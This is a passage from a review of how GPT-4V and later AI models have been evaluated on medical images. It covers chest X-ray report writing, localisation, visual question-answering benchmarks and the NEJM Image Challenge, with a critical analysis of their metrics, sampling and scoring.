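GPT-4V had the lowest BLEU-4 and CIDEr scores of the methods compared. Liu and colleagues attribute the low CIDEr score to GPT-4V's reports lacking words typical of MIMIC-CXR. Models trained on that dataset learn one hospital's phrasing, so both scores partly measure familiarity with that phrasing and are weak evidence that GPT-4V misread the images.

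The clinical scores looked better. GPT-4V had a precision of 0.353, a recall of 0.365 and an F1 of 0.330, while METransformer had an F1 of 0.334. But Liu and colleagues seem to have calculated the two F1 scores differently. The formula above gives METransformer's reported F1 from its precision and recall, but it would give GPT-4V 0.359. *Pre-training, Reasoning, Benchmarking* (2026) lists the same precision and recall for METransformer but an F1 of 0.311, and marks the model's averaging method as unclear. We therefore can't tell from these numbers which model was ahead. Neither did well, since a precision near 0.36 means that on average almost two in three reported conditions were absent from the radiologist's report.

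A trained radiologist compared 100 randomly chosen generated reports with the originals, rating the consistency of 10 as high, 35 as medium and 55 as low. Liu and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that GPT-4V can generate high-quality reports. They argue that conventional scores underrate it, because BLEU put 97 of the same 100 reports in the low group.

That comparison depends on how they formed the groups. They rescaled each set of scores so that the worst report got 0 and the best got 100, then called everything below 40 low. A single unusually good match can therefore lower the other reports' rescaled scores. If most BLEU scores lay below 0.1 and one report reached 0.4, a score of 0.1 would become 25 and count as low. With CIDEr, however, only 42 reports were low, fewer than the radiologist's 55. So the group sizes can't show that the reports were better than their scores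 indicated.

Rankings are more informative because stretching the scale does not change them. The group used Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of reports and measures how often the score and the radiologist put them in the same order. It is 0 for unrelated rankings and 1 for complete agreement. Tau was 0.03 for BLEU-4 and 0.05 for CIDEr, neither distinguishable from zero, and 0.24 for clinical F1 (p = 0.002). Clinical F1 put pairs of reports in the same order as the radiologist roughly two times in three, compared with about half the time for BLEU-4, which is the rate expected by chance.

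They disagreed mainly because the radiologist compared findings, while BLEU and CIDEr measure word overlap. Original reports also leave things out. In one case GPT-4V described a medical device that was visible in the image but absent from the original report, which lowered its word overlap. To avoid this problem, *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* used same-day CT scans as the reference standard for both the generated reports and the radiologists' own.

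However, the radiologist's ratings could be generous. In the example that Liu and colleagues print, the original report describes probable infection in both lungs, a moderately enlarged heart and several stents. GPT-4V found the lung changes but not the stents or the enlarged heart, and it reported a shift of the heart and mediastinum to the right that the original doesn't mention. The radiologist still gave GPT-4V's report the top rating and considered the shift consistent with the original. The study used one rater and three broad levels, so it can't show whether another radiologist would have agreed.

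### Finding the place, and a narrower title

To test localisation, Liu and colleagues used MS-CXR, a set of 1,162 pairs of chest X-rays and short descriptions, for which radiologists had marked the regions described. The prompt gave the image size and the description, so GPT-4V only had to supply a box showing where the finding was. The mean overlap between its boxes and the radiologists' (intersection over union) was 8.3 per cent. A box of the right size would get that score if it were about 85 per cent of its width too far to one side. Seven specialised methods scored between 22.9 and 59.4 per cent.

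Wu and colleagues' mean overlap was about twice as high, but their targets included organs, whose usual position a model can guess, whereas MS-CXR covers only signs of disease in the heart and lungs. The larger test confirms the earlier finding, which is therefore unlikely to be the result of bad luck with a few images.

When the study came out in the journal *Meta-Radiology*, its title referred to "chest X-ray image analysis" instead of "medical image analysis". The narrower title was fair, because the tests of report writing and localisation used only chest X-rays, and only the question-answering test included images of the head and abdomen. MIMIC-CXR represents a single hospital between 2011 and 2016. Wu and colleagues had covered far more of the body than the Sydney group, but with a handful of cases for each part rather than thousands for one.

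### Separate tests of reading and writing

In July 2024, Jiang, Chen and colleagues responded to the favourable case studies, including *The Dawn of LMMs* and the *Holistic Evaluation*, in *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet*. They randomly selected 300 examinations from MIMIC-CXR and 300 from IU X-Ray, and sent them to the November 2023 developer version of GPT-4V.

They used five prompts to rule out bad wording as the cause of poor results. The first asked for a report. The second added the indication, a short note from the referring doctor on why the patient needed the X-ray. The third told the model to decide on the 14 CheXbert conditions before writing, and the fourth had it list those decisions before writing the report. The fifth supplied example images with their reports. The table gives the results for MIMIC-CXR, with macro-averaged F1 for conditions that are present.

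| Prompt | BLEU-1 | F1, 14 conditions | F1, 5 common conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.299 | 0.117 | 0.124 |
| With indication | 0.323 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| With instructions on conditions | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.236 |
| List of conditions, then report | 0.236 | 0.151 | 0.233 |
| With example reports | 0.294 | 0.085 | 0.036 |
| Best published specialised model | 0.402 | 0.473 | 0.516 |

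GPT-4V's best BLEU-1 score was 80 per cent of the highest reported for specialised models, but its best F1 over 14 conditions was only 38 per cent of theirs. Its reports were much closer to a radiologist's in wording than in clinical content. On IU X-Ray, no prompt raised the F1 above 0.072. The specialised models' scores come from other groups' papers and not from the same 300 examinations, but a difference in sampling would not easily explain such a wide clinical gap.

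The scores exclude refusals. When the prompt included example reports, GPT-4V often replied that it could not interpret medical images, so Jiang and colleagues obtained findings sections for only 61 of 183 MIMIC-CXR cases. The low F1 in that row is therefore based on a third of the cases, which may not be typical.

Jiang and colleagues' F1 of 0.12 to 0.18 doesn't necessarily contradict the 0.330 that Liu and colleagues found on the same dataset, because the two groups used different samples and prompts and probably averaged F1 differently. Jiang and colleagues used a macro average, which falls sharply when a model misses rare conditions. Their lower figure is more useful because they describe their metrics in enough detail for others to repeat the calculation.

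The researchers then tested how well GPT-4V read the images by asking it for a list of conditions instead of a report. The F1 over 14 conditions was 0.146 on MIMIC-CXR and 0.049 on IU X-Ray, about as low as in the full reports. GPT-4V reported fluid around the lungs in 190 of the 300 MIMIC-CXR patients, but the radiologists had reported it in only 65, so at least 125 of GPT-4V's findings were false alarms.

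A further test examined whether the model's answers depended on the image at all. Jiang and colleagues grouped the MIMIC-CXR patients by their true conditions and counted how often GPT-4V named each condition in each group. A model that can read X-rays should report an enlarged heart more often in the group that has one. The chi-square statistic measures how far the counts depart from what they would be if all groups received the same mix of answers:

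χ² = sum of (observed count − expected count)² / expected count

With 13 conditions and 13 groups, chance alone would produce a value of around 144. The radiologists' labels gave 1,770, but GPT-4V's gave 74, so its mix of answers showed no sign of varying with the disease.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4V does not interpret chest X-rays meaningfully. Their evidence is strong, but it does not quite show that the model detected nothing. The radiologists' labels were bound to differ between the groups because they were used to define them. Many patients also belonged to several groups, which makes the groups look more alike. In a finer analysis of the six most frequent conditions, GPT-4V's answers varied with the group in 9 of 30 comparisons, when chance would produce one or two. The answer that varied most consistently was "support devices", meaning tubes, wires and pacemakers. GPT-4V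 could apparently detect bright metal and plastic but could not reliably recognise disease.

To test GPT-4V's writing, the team withheld the image and gave the model the correct list of conditions. F1 for the conditions in the impression section on MIMIC-CXR rose from 0.118 to 0.885, as expected when the prompt contained the answers. BLEU-4, a standard measure of word overlap, fell from 0.018 to 0.007 even though the reports had gone from mostly wrong to mostly right about the patients' conditions.

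A radiologist then rated 50 of these reports without knowing who or what had written them. For comparison, the team added the original reports and reports from LLaMA-2, a smaller language model they had trained on reports from the same hospital.

| | Clinically usable | Accuracy (1–5) | Completeness (1–5) | Clarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reports | 50 of 50 | 4.72 | 4.84 | 4.84 |
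| LLaMA-2, given the conditions | 42 of 50 | 4.12 | 4.62 | 4.88 |
| GPT-4V, given the conditions | 43 of 50 | 4.06 | 4.04 | 3.68 |

Jiang and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4V wrote less well than the smaller model. In one example it mentioned a "lung opacity which may be due to various etiologies" without saying where it was. But 86 per cent of its reports were usable once it had the right conditions, so its reading of the images was a much bigger problem than its writing. This helps explain the early praise, because a person can see that the writing is fluent from a few reports, but has to check each one against the image to notice the misreadings.

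The published version of *GPT-4V Cannot Generate Radiology Reports Yet* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps its original title, but its main results are for GPT-4o, and "GPT-4V" in the text usually means that newer model. It also adds 200 examinations from a third dataset, CheXpert Plus. On MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.134 with the plain request and 0.273 with the indication. That was better than GPT-4V but still far below the record of 0.473 for specialised models.

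### Disease codes and sides of the body

Zhou, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating GPT-V4 (GPT-4 with Vision) on Detection of Radiological Findings*, asked GPT-4V for a table instead of prose. Each row had to give a finding, its code in the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) and the side of the body. They drew 50 chest X-rays at random from a National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection and 50 from the Medical Imaging and Data Resource Center (MIDRC). They set ten aside as a source of examples and tested the model on the other 90.

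To build the reference standard, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 turn each radiologist's report into a table. Three readers from a pool of five radiologists and trainees checked each table and kept a finding if at least two accepted it. In the paper's printed example, the reference has four findings and GPT-4V listed five, two of which had matching codes, giving a precision of 2/5, a recall of 2/4 and an F1 of 0.44. The group calculated F1 for each X-ray and averaged the results.

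| Average F1, per cent | NIH, no examples | NIH, two examples | MIDRC, no examples | MIDRC, two examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code correct | 7 | 11 | 18 | 34 |
| Code and side correct | 5 | 3 | 6 | 19 |

GPT-4V scored poorly partly because it listed too few findings. Without examples, it listed 102 findings for the NIH images, compared with 220 in the reference, and 144 for the MIDRC images, compared with 261. Even if all of them had been correct, it would have missed about half of the reference findings. Scores fell further when GPT-4V also had to name the correct side, consistent with the left-right errors that OpenAI's testers and Yang and colleagues had found.

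Showing GPT-4V two worked examples nearly doubled the F1 for codes on MIDRC. Zhou and colleagues warn that the model may have favoured codes from the examples, which would raise the score without the model reading the image any better. They also write that examples improved F1 whether or not the side had to match, but in their own figures for the NIH images, F1 fell from about 5 to 3 per cent when it had to match.

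The format also gave no credit for near misses. ICD-10 has separate codes for unspecified pneumonia, lobar pneumonia and an abnormal shadow on a lung image. A model that detects the right white patch but picks a neighbouring code scores nothing, so the test measures coding as well as vision. Breathing tubes and central venous catheters were among the findings that GPT-4V missed most often, although Jiang and colleagues found that its answers tracked devices best. Perhaps it detected the tubes but left them out because the table was for disease codes.

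One of the three NIH readers agreed with the final reference table no more than expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect, 0 is none), was −0.06 for that reader and 0.78 and 0.96 for the other two. This weakness in the reference may explain some of the gap between the two collections, but an F1 of 7 per cent is so low that even a much better reference would be unlikely to make it a good result.

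### Report writing by later models

By 2025, many specialised models wrote better chest radiograph reports than GPT-4V. Zhang and colleagues compared it with 23 other models, nearly all of them built for medical images, on 10,000 examinations from 67 American institutions. GPT-4V came 22nd on the main ranking score, 23rd on BLEU and 10th on GREEN. Even the top-ranked model, MedVersa, wrote reports free of significant errors for only 43 per cent of abnormal examinations, compared with 89 per cent of normal ones.

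Newer general models also did poorly in a 2026 test by Mall and colleagues, who work for the radiology software company Harrison.ai. They built a mock version of the written-case examination for British radiologists, with 16 papers of 25 X-rays each. Slightly more than half of the X-rays are of the chest, and all are abnormal, so a stock normal report would score zero. A language model awarded up to five marks per case, mainly for the diagnosis.

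| Model | Mean score out of 125 | Papers passed |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1.5+ (the company's own) | 74.8 | 10 of 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.6 | 0 of 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.9 | 0 of 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 23.6 | 0 of 16 |

The average pass mark was 73.2. The company's radiologists thought that about half marks would be enough, but GPT-5.4 got 36 per cent. It got 78 per cent on multiple-choice diagnosis questions in the same report, most of which had four options. The cases were different, but the gap fits the expectation that writing down a finding unprompted is harder than recognising it in a list.

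The settings put the general models at a disadvantage. Mall and colleagues switched off GPT-5.4's step-by-step reasoning and limited Claude to 100 tokens, or about 75 words, per answer. The company also had a commercial interest in the result, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam gives a rough idea of how well these models wrote reports under tight limits in mid-2026, and probably underestimates what they could do under looser ones. It can't show how much they had improved on GPT-4V, because the images and scoring differ.

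## Question-and-answer datasets for medical images

Written reports are hard to score, as the chest X-ray studies show. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by using visual question answering (VQA), which pairs each image with a question whose answer is a word, a phrase or a choice from a list. The same scoring rule can then apply to brain scans, skin photographs and microscope slides.

The questions in these datasets come from different sources. Clinicians wrote the questions in VQA-RAD, which Lau, Gayen and colleagues (2018) presented in *A dataset of clinically generated visual questions and answers about radiology images*. For *OmniMedVQA*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) generated questions from the labels of existing image collections. For *MedXpertQA*, Zuo, Qu and colleagues (2025) took questions from medical exams and quizzes, and the part of the benchmark with images is called MedXpertQA-MM.

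| | VQA-RAD | OmniMedVQA | MedXpertQA-MM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 3,515 (451 in the test set) | 127,995 | 2,000 |
| Images | 315 | 118,010 | about 2,850 |
| Source of images | Online teaching archive | 73 labelled collections | Exams and picture quizzes |
| Who wrote the questions | 15 clinical trainees | Researchers' templates, reworded by GPT-3.5 | Exam writers, reworded by two language models |
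| Answer format | Yes or no, or a short answer | Two to four options | Five options |
| Scoring | By hand, with half marks | Program matches the answer to an option | Program checks the chosen option |

### Trainees' questions and exam questions

Lau and colleagues took their images from MedPix, an open archive of teaching cases. They used one image per patient: 104 slices of the head, 107 chest X-rays and 104 CT slices of the abdomen, none marked with arrows or circles. The trainees wrote questions as if they were asking a colleague, and each question had to be answerable from the image alone. They also paraphrased one another's questions. Over a third of the original questions ask whether something is present, and only 1 per cent ask for a count.

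The trainees could read the image's caption while they wrote, which helped them get the answers right, but some mistakes remained. For *MuVAM* (2021), medical imaging experts checked the dataset item by item and produced a corrected version.

Hand marking allowed partial credit. For a question asking which lobe contains the lesion, "right lung" earns half a point if the correct answer is "right upper lobe". On closed questions, answering "no" every time scored 48.9 per cent, and the best model of 2018 scored 60.6 per cent. But the constant "no" scored higher than every model on BLEU, which measures word overlap. The best model also answered yes to "Is the heart enlarged?" and no to "Is cardiomegaly present?", which means the same thing. Its answers differed in 48 of 151 such reworded pairs.

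Zuo and colleagues started with 10,868 image questions, from sources such as American licensing exams, radiology exams and the picture quiz of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They wanted hard questions, so they used the answers of earlier test-takers to calculate a Brier score for each one:

B = [(y₁ − q₁)² + … + (y_N − q_N)²] / N

Here *q* is the share of people who chose an option, *y* is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others, and *N* is the number of options. Suppose 30 per cent of people get a five-option question right. The score is 0.12 if the rest spread evenly over the wrong options and 0.20 if they all choose the same one. A question can therefore score high because it has a tempting wrong answer, as well as because few people get it right.

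The team dropped questions with low scores, which left 5,133. They then tested these on several AI models, removing any that a small model answered correctly in all four attempts and keeping those that every model got wrong, which left 2,125. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reworded the questions to reduce the risk of leakage, and licensed physicians checked the results.

In the first tests, GPT-4o scored 42.8 per cent, and o1, tested on a tenth of the questions, scored 56.3 per cent. Medical students and trainees preparing for licensing exams had averaged 45.5 per cent on the original versions. The filters selected questions that were difficult for people and models, including GPT-4o, so none of these figures estimates accuracy on ordinary exam questions.

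### How a label becomes a multiple-choice question

OmniMedVQA needed no question writers because its source collections already had labels, such as the diagnosis. One of them contains microscope images of cancer cells from three diseases. An image from it becomes a test item in four steps:

1. Hu and colleagues take an image with its label, "chronic lymphocytic leukaemia".
2. They write a template for the collection, "What is the specific diagnosis for the cancer cells in this image?", to which the label is the answer.
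3. GPT-3.5, working from the text, rewords the question and makes up between one and three wrong answers.
4. People inspect the finished items.

The label is the first possible source of error. Almost half of the items come from RadImageNet, a large collection of scans. *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) describes each RadImageNet image as having one modality, one body part and one pathology label. A knee scan labelled as a torn ligament may also show fluid in the joint. If "joint fluid" is among the wrong options, the item has two correct answers but the key accepts only one. GPT-3.5 could not prevent this because it was not given the scan. It could also make the item too easy by offering options that no one would consider for a knee.

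Zuo and colleagues' review gives an idea of how often rewriting by a language model goes wrong. In the text-only half of MedXpertQA, physicians found unsuitable options in 399 of about 2,600 questions. In the image half, where the options were mostly unchanged, they found inconsistent information in 217 of 2,105. The physicians corrected most of the faulty questions and deleted the rest. Hu and colleagues also had people check their items but do not report how many errors the checks found. Their published list of sources labels nine collections of microscope slides as MRI, although their totals by modality count the slides correctly.

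Scoring can introduce errors too. Some models answered in free text instead of choosing an option, so Hu and colleagues had a program pick the option most similar to the reply. They also tried a second method, which calculates how likely the model is to produce each option and takes the most likely one as its answer. BLIP-2, a general model that scored highest under the first method, got 50.7 per cent overall with that method and 33.4 per cent with the second, where chance was 28.3 per cent. On ultrasound images, its score rose from 37 per cent with the first method to 82 per cent with the second. The images and the model were the same, so these scores depend heavily on how the tester extracts an answer.

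Some wrong answers result from flaws in the questions or scoring rather than in the model. During the development of *MedQA-MM* (2026), a set of 1,000 difficult image questions, three medical experts sorted 70 model errors by main cause. They attributed 15 to misreading the image and 21 to faulty reasoning. The other 34 involved defective questions, scoring problems or models being misled by cues such as the question's wording.

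### GPT-4V on 133 chosen questions

Hu and colleagues tested twelve openly available models but not GPT-4V. In October 2023, Yan, Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4V in *Multimodal ChatGPT for Medical Applications* by typing 133 questions into the ChatGPT website. Of these, 77 were pathology questions from PathVQA. According to *Medical Visual Question Answering* (2021), a program generated PathVQA's questions from material in textbooks and digital libraries. The other 56 were radiology questions from VQA-RAD and from PMC-VQA, which draws on medical papers.

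Yan and colleagues selected the questions by hand, as in a case-based probe, but marked GPT-4V's answers against reference answers and reported a score, as in a benchmark. They asked each question once, in a new chat, and counted refusals, vague answers and incomplete answers as wrong.

| Accuracy, per cent | Pathology (77 questions) | Radiology (56 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 29.9 | 50.0 |
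| Closed questions | 35.3 | 50.0 |
| Easy | 75.0 | 81.3 |
| Medium | 15.2 | 59.1 |
| Hard | 8.3 | 11.1 |

The easy questions were mostly about recognising the type of image or an object in it, and the hard ones were often about diagnosis. Wu and colleagues had found the same decline without calculating a score. Yan and colleagues describe GPT-4V's result on closed pathology questions as worse than random guessing, but a random guesser always answers yes or no, whereas GPT-4V sometimes hedged. When asked whether a brain showed atrophy, it mentioned "potential volume changes", which the team marked wrong because a volume can increase or decrease. The low score fairly measures how useful the answers were, but it does not show that GPT-4V systematically misread the slides.

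The overall percentages also depend on the choice of questions. The researchers added more radiology questions about position and size after noticing that GPT-4V had trouble with both, and they also chose the share of hard questions. With the same accuracy at each difficulty level, GPT-4V would have scored 58 per cent on a radiology set that was half easy, a quarter medium and a quarter hard, but 41 per cent if half the set had been hard instead.

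GPT-4V got 5 of 8 position questions and 5 of 9 size questions right, both above its radiology average, yet the paper tries to explain its "lower accuracy" on position and size. Even if the eight position questions had been a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for accuracy on such questions would run from about 24 to 91 per cent.

The individual answers are more informative than the subtotals. Yan and colleagues describe seven recurring behaviours:

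- GPT-4V often needed a reminder of how a scan is oriented before it could tell left from right.
- It judged heart size fairly well on chest X-rays, but on CT it tended to reply that it would need more slices. That is a reasonable thing to say about a single slice, though it earned no marks.
- It relied on the text. When a question mentioned systemic sclerosis and Sjögren syndrome, it named a broad class of antibodies common in such diseases and missed the specific staining pattern in the image.
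- It paid too much attention to marks on the image. Asked about an abnormal lymph node and then about a normal one, it pointed to the same arrow both times. In an image of the heart's arteries, it said that the one artery without a printed label was not visible.
- It made diagnostic errors, such as treating dark purple areas on a kidney slide as a build-up of cells when they may have been flaws in the preparation.
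- It often declined to answer and recommended a professional.
- It gave long explanations, even for yes-or-no questions.

The arrow is the most convincing of these examples because the testers changed one word and kept the same image. Lau and colleagues excluded marked images from VQA-RAD, so a benchmark made only from their images could not have revealed this fault.

### A question and its opposite

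Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4V whether one part of a breast contained distorted tissue, and it answered yes, but they did not ask the same question about a healthy part. *Worse than Random?* (Yan, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProbMed, a benchmark built around this kind of check. Most of its questions with the answer "yes" are paired with one whose answer is "no". For example, a model might be asked whether a chest X-ray shows fluid around the lungs, which it does, and whether it shows a collapsed lung, which it doesn't. The model gets credit only if it answers both correctly.

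A model that always answers yes gets one question in each pair right, so it scores 50 per cent on single questions and 0 per cent on pairs. Random guessing also scores 50 per cent on single questions, on average, but gets both questions right in a quarter of the pairs (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). The paired score therefore distinguishes two strategies that score the same on single questions.

The team first tried this on VQA-RAD, taking 118 questions whose answer was yes and writing an opposite question for each by hand. They then ran the test on the full ProbMed set.

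| Accuracy, per cent | Single questions | Both in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|
| Always yes | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Coin toss | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4V, VQA-RAD pairs | 58.5 | 33.9 |
| GPT-4V, ProbMed | 75.7 | 55.3 |

The two VQA-RAD scores are enough to work out what happened in the 118 pairs. If *b* is the share of pairs with both answers right and *o* the share with exactly one right, then

single-question accuracy = b + o / 2

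GPT-4V got both questions right in 40 pairs (33.9 per cent), so it must have got one right in 58 (49.2 per cent) and neither right in 20. This is only slightly better than chance, which would be expected to give about 30, 59 and 30. In the 58 pairs with one right answer, GPT-4V either contradicted itself, by giving the same answer to a question and its opposite, or failed to answer one of them.

Scoring questions in pairs can also reverse a ranking. LLaVA-v1, an open model, beat GPT-4V on single VQA-RAD questions, answering 62.3 per cent correctly, but fell behind it on pairs, getting only 25.4 per cent right.

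ProbMed is much larger, with 57,132 questions about 6,303 images. Most of the images come from medical papers and the rest from a public chest X-ray collection. GPT-4 extracted the findings from the papers' captions, and a program combined them with randomly chosen false ones. In the scores by category, an image counted as correct only if the model answered every question in that category correctly. With *k* yes-or-no questions, the chance of doing so by guessing is 0.5 to the power *k*, which varies because some images have more questions than others.

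| Category | GPT-4V, per cent | Chance, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging modality | 92.5 | 25.0 |
| Organ | 71.7 | 25.0 |
| Whether anything is abnormal | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| Condition or finding | 35.2 | 35.7 |
| Position of the finding | 22.4 | 36.5 |

GPT-4V scored worse than chance, as the paper's title suggests, only on questions about position. It was level with chance on conditions and slightly above it on abnormality. The abnormality questions were not paired, because each image had only one. Refusals also lowered the scores, as hedging had in the 133-question test. Among images whose modality and organ GPT-4V had recognised, about a third of its errors on abnormality were refusals.

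In the team's error analysis, GPT-4V denied a real finding in 52 per cent of its errors and accepted a false one in 42 per cent, so a tendency to answer yes does not explain the result on conditions. Other models' errors were more one-sided. *RadImageNet-VQA* suggests that medical models often answer that disease is present without relying on the image.

Some of ProbMed's reference answers are wrong. Two medically trained reviewers checked 1,090 questions and found 97.8 per cent of the answers correct. If errors are independent, both reference answers in a pair are correct about 95.6 per cent of the time, which is roughly the highest score a perfect reader could get. Captions also omit some conditions, so a randomly chosen "false" condition may be visible in the image. These faults are far too small to account for GPT-4V's score of 22 per cent on position questions.

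*MediConfusion* (2024) applies the same question to two images, rather than asking two questions about one image. A language model wrote the questions, and a radiologist rated each from 1 to 10. The dataset includes only pairs in which both halves scored at least 5, which is a stricter check than inspecting a sample.

### Counting what a benchmark covers

Hu and colleagues describe OmniMedVQA as comprehensive, with 12 modalities and more than 20 body parts. Their counts show that the items are unevenly spread.

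| Modality | Items | Share, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 32,705 | 25.6 |
| Microscopy | 21,743 | 17.0 |
| CT | 15,836 | 12.4 |
| Ultrasound | 10,991 | 8.6 |
| Photographs of the retina | 10,815 | 8.4 |
| Infrared images | 9,785 | 7.6 |
| X-ray | 9,711 | 7.6 |
| Five others combined | 16,409 | 12.8 |

The three most common modalities supply 55 per cent of the items. Infrared images slightly outnumber X-rays, but all the infrared images come from a single collection of eye images, taken from a paper on locating pupils. RadImageNet accounts for 44 per cent of the benchmark. The benchmark's coverage depends on which collections other researchers had already labelled, so it is a poor guide to the mix of images found in hospitals.

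Question types are just as unevenly represented. Diagnosis accounts for 57 per cent of the items, and recognising the modality or body part accounts for another 31 per cent. Only 2 per cent are about how severe a lesion is, although severity often determines treatment.

An overall average gives each item equal weight, so small groups hardly affect it. BLIP-2 got about half of the 338 items from colposcopy, an examination of the cervix, right. If it had got them all wrong, its overall score would have fallen by only 0.13 percentage points. Models with similar averages can also differ widely on particular kinds of item. InstructBLIP, a general model, scored 42.5 per cent overall, and MedVInT, a medical model, scored 41.5 per cent. On severity, InstructBLIP scored 54.6 per cent and MedVInT 15.5 per cent, well below chance. On CT, MedVInT scored 12 points higher than InstructBLIP.

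The other datasets have more obvious gaps. VQA-RAD has no images of limbs or breasts, and no ultrasound. Half of ProbMed's images are chest X-rays, while only 40 are chest MRI scans. MedXpertQA-MM includes charts, tables and documents as well as scans, so its score doesn't only measure how well a model reads scans. Its questions also mostly reflect medical practice in the United States.

A test can also be smaller than its number of questions implies. *RadImageNet-VQA* has 9,000 questions about 1,000 images, and VQA-RAD has about 11 per image. If a model misreads one scan, it may get several questions wrong for the same reason, so the results are less precise than if each question were about a different patient.

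*Sage-Med* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, introduces a medical model that averaged 58.3 per cent on 31 public image benchmarks. The tasks include answering questions, writing reports and locating findings. Because these have different scoring rules and chance levels, the average does not show how often the model reads a scan correctly, though it can help rank models on the same set of tasks.

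### Recent scores on MedXpertQA-MM

General models have improved greatly on MedXpertQA-MM since GPT-4o's 42.8 per cent. Mercor, a company that publishes AI benchmarks, listed these results in September 2026:

| Model | Score, per cent |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 83.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 79.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.2 |

All five are far above the trainees' 45.5 per cent. The gain is too large to be due to chance, but the score does not show whether it comes from better image reading, better medical reasoning, or questions that a model could answer from the patient's history alone. One sample question describes a man with heart trouble who had travelled to South America, shows a biopsy of his heart and offers "parasitic infection" as an option. A well-read student might suspect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that occurs there and can damage the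 heart, before looking at the biopsy. On another 200 questions that Mercor kept private, the same five models scored between 61 and 65 per cent.

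## The NEJM Image Challenge: scoring answers and checking the reasoning

Some MedXpertQA questions come from the Image Challenge, an online picture quiz run by the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), and several groups tested GPT-4V on the quiz itself. Each item has an image, a text of 4 to 128 words ending in a question, and five options, one of them correct. The images include photographs of skin, eyes and mouths as well as X-rays and scans. The NEJM calls the quiz a popular feature for medical professionals in its quiz app's description, and tells players to keep trying until they answer correctly.

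The journal also publishes the share of readers who chose each option. The median question has about 90,000 votes, so testers already have a human comparison and can see which wrong answers people often choose. But the voters are whoever used the site, and their average score is easy for a specialist to beat.

### Scores on the whole quiz

In *Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions*, Buckley, Diao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4V on nearly every Image Challenge question published since 2005. In the first version of the paper, from November 2023, the model got 61 per cent of more than 930 cases right, compared with 49 per cent for readers. A revision a year later covers 945 cases and uses GPT-4V Turbo, a newer version of the model.

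| Questions | Number | Readers, per cent correct | GPT-4V Turbo, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 945 | 49 | 63 |
| Easy | 304 | 65 | 77 |
| Medium | 325 | 49 | 69 |
| Hard | 316 | 35 | 42 |
| Published before 2018 | 632 | 49 | 54 |
| January 2018 to April 2023 | 278 | 51 | 79 |
| After April 2023 | 35 | 49 | 89 |

The model outscored the readers at every level of difficulty. It was weaker on radiology images in the first version, but in the revision GPT-4V Turbo beat the readers on those too.

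GPT-4V Turbo's lead over the readers depended on the text in the questions. Buckley and colleagues sorted the questions by length into ten equal groups. The model did worse than the readers on the shortest questions, which contain little more than "What is the diagnosis?" It overtook them after the third group, and its accuracy rose by about 10 per cent of its previous value with each step up in length, a rate that would more than double the score over nine steps. The model got 48 per cent of all questions right without seeing the image.

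Two cases show the difference. The first has a photograph of a chest and no history. In that case, 79 per cent of readers recognised pectus excavatum, a sunken breastbone, while GPT-4V chose pectus carinatum, a protruding breastbone. The second describes a recent immigrant from Pakistan with skin lesions that neither itched nor felt numb. Only a quarter of readers chose the right answer, leprosy. GPT-4V chose scrofula, a form of tuberculosis, from the photograph alone, but leprosy when it also had the text.

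Readers did no better on questions with longer texts, and Buckley and colleagues contrast this with the models. But the journal's editors did not assign text lengths at random. They may write more when the image alone is not enough to settle the diagnosis, so the difficulty of the image could offset any help readers get from the text. Buckley and colleagues also note that radiologists and pathologists use written information to improve their diagnoses. The finding about the model is firmer because the team also varied what it received for the same questions.

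Text length also complicates the check for leakage. GPT-4V Turbo's training data ran to April 2023, so it can't have included the 35 newest questions with their answers, yet the model did best on those. Buckley and colleagues infer that the risk of inflated scores was low. But recent questions have longer texts, which would raise the score on them and could hide any boost from leakage on the older questions. With 35 questions, the confidence interval is also wide, from 73 to 97 per cent.

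The group ran a second test on 69 of the journal's clinicopathological conferences, which are long, difficult hospital cases in which an expert works towards a diagnosis. The model had to list possible diagnoses, and one physician checked whether the list included the final diagnosis and rated its quality. Adding the images to the case text either made no difference or made the results worse. The text was already highly informative, which left less for the images to add, but a reader who understood the images should not do worse with them.

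### A prompt in three parts

To find out how often a correct choice rested on a misread image, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine*, graded GPT-4V's reasoning along with its answers. They took the 207 most recent questions, from January 2020 to February 2024. Their prompt asked the model to write three sections in order:

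1. "Image comprehension", a description of the image.
2. "Recall of medical knowledge", with useful facts that the question did not mention.
3. "Step-by-step reasoning", which used the first two sections to reach an answer.

The separate sections help a grader locate an error. If GPT-4V confuses two diseases that cause rashes, the grader can more easily tell whether it misdescribed the rash or described it correctly but was wrong about which disease causes it.

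A senior medical student answered all the questions and sorted them into nine specialties. Nine physicians, one per specialty, answered 13 to 34 questions each, first from memory and then with reference sources such as internet searches. GPT-4V had no web access. Jin and colleagues also tried BiomedCLIP, a smaller model that matches images to captions. It chose the option that best fitted the image, without using the question text.

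| | Correct answers out of 207 | Accuracy, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, with reference sources | 197 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4V | 169 | 81.6 |
| Physicians, from memory | 161 | 77.8 |
| Medical student, from memory | 127 | 61.4 |
| BiomedCLIP | 52 | 25.1 |

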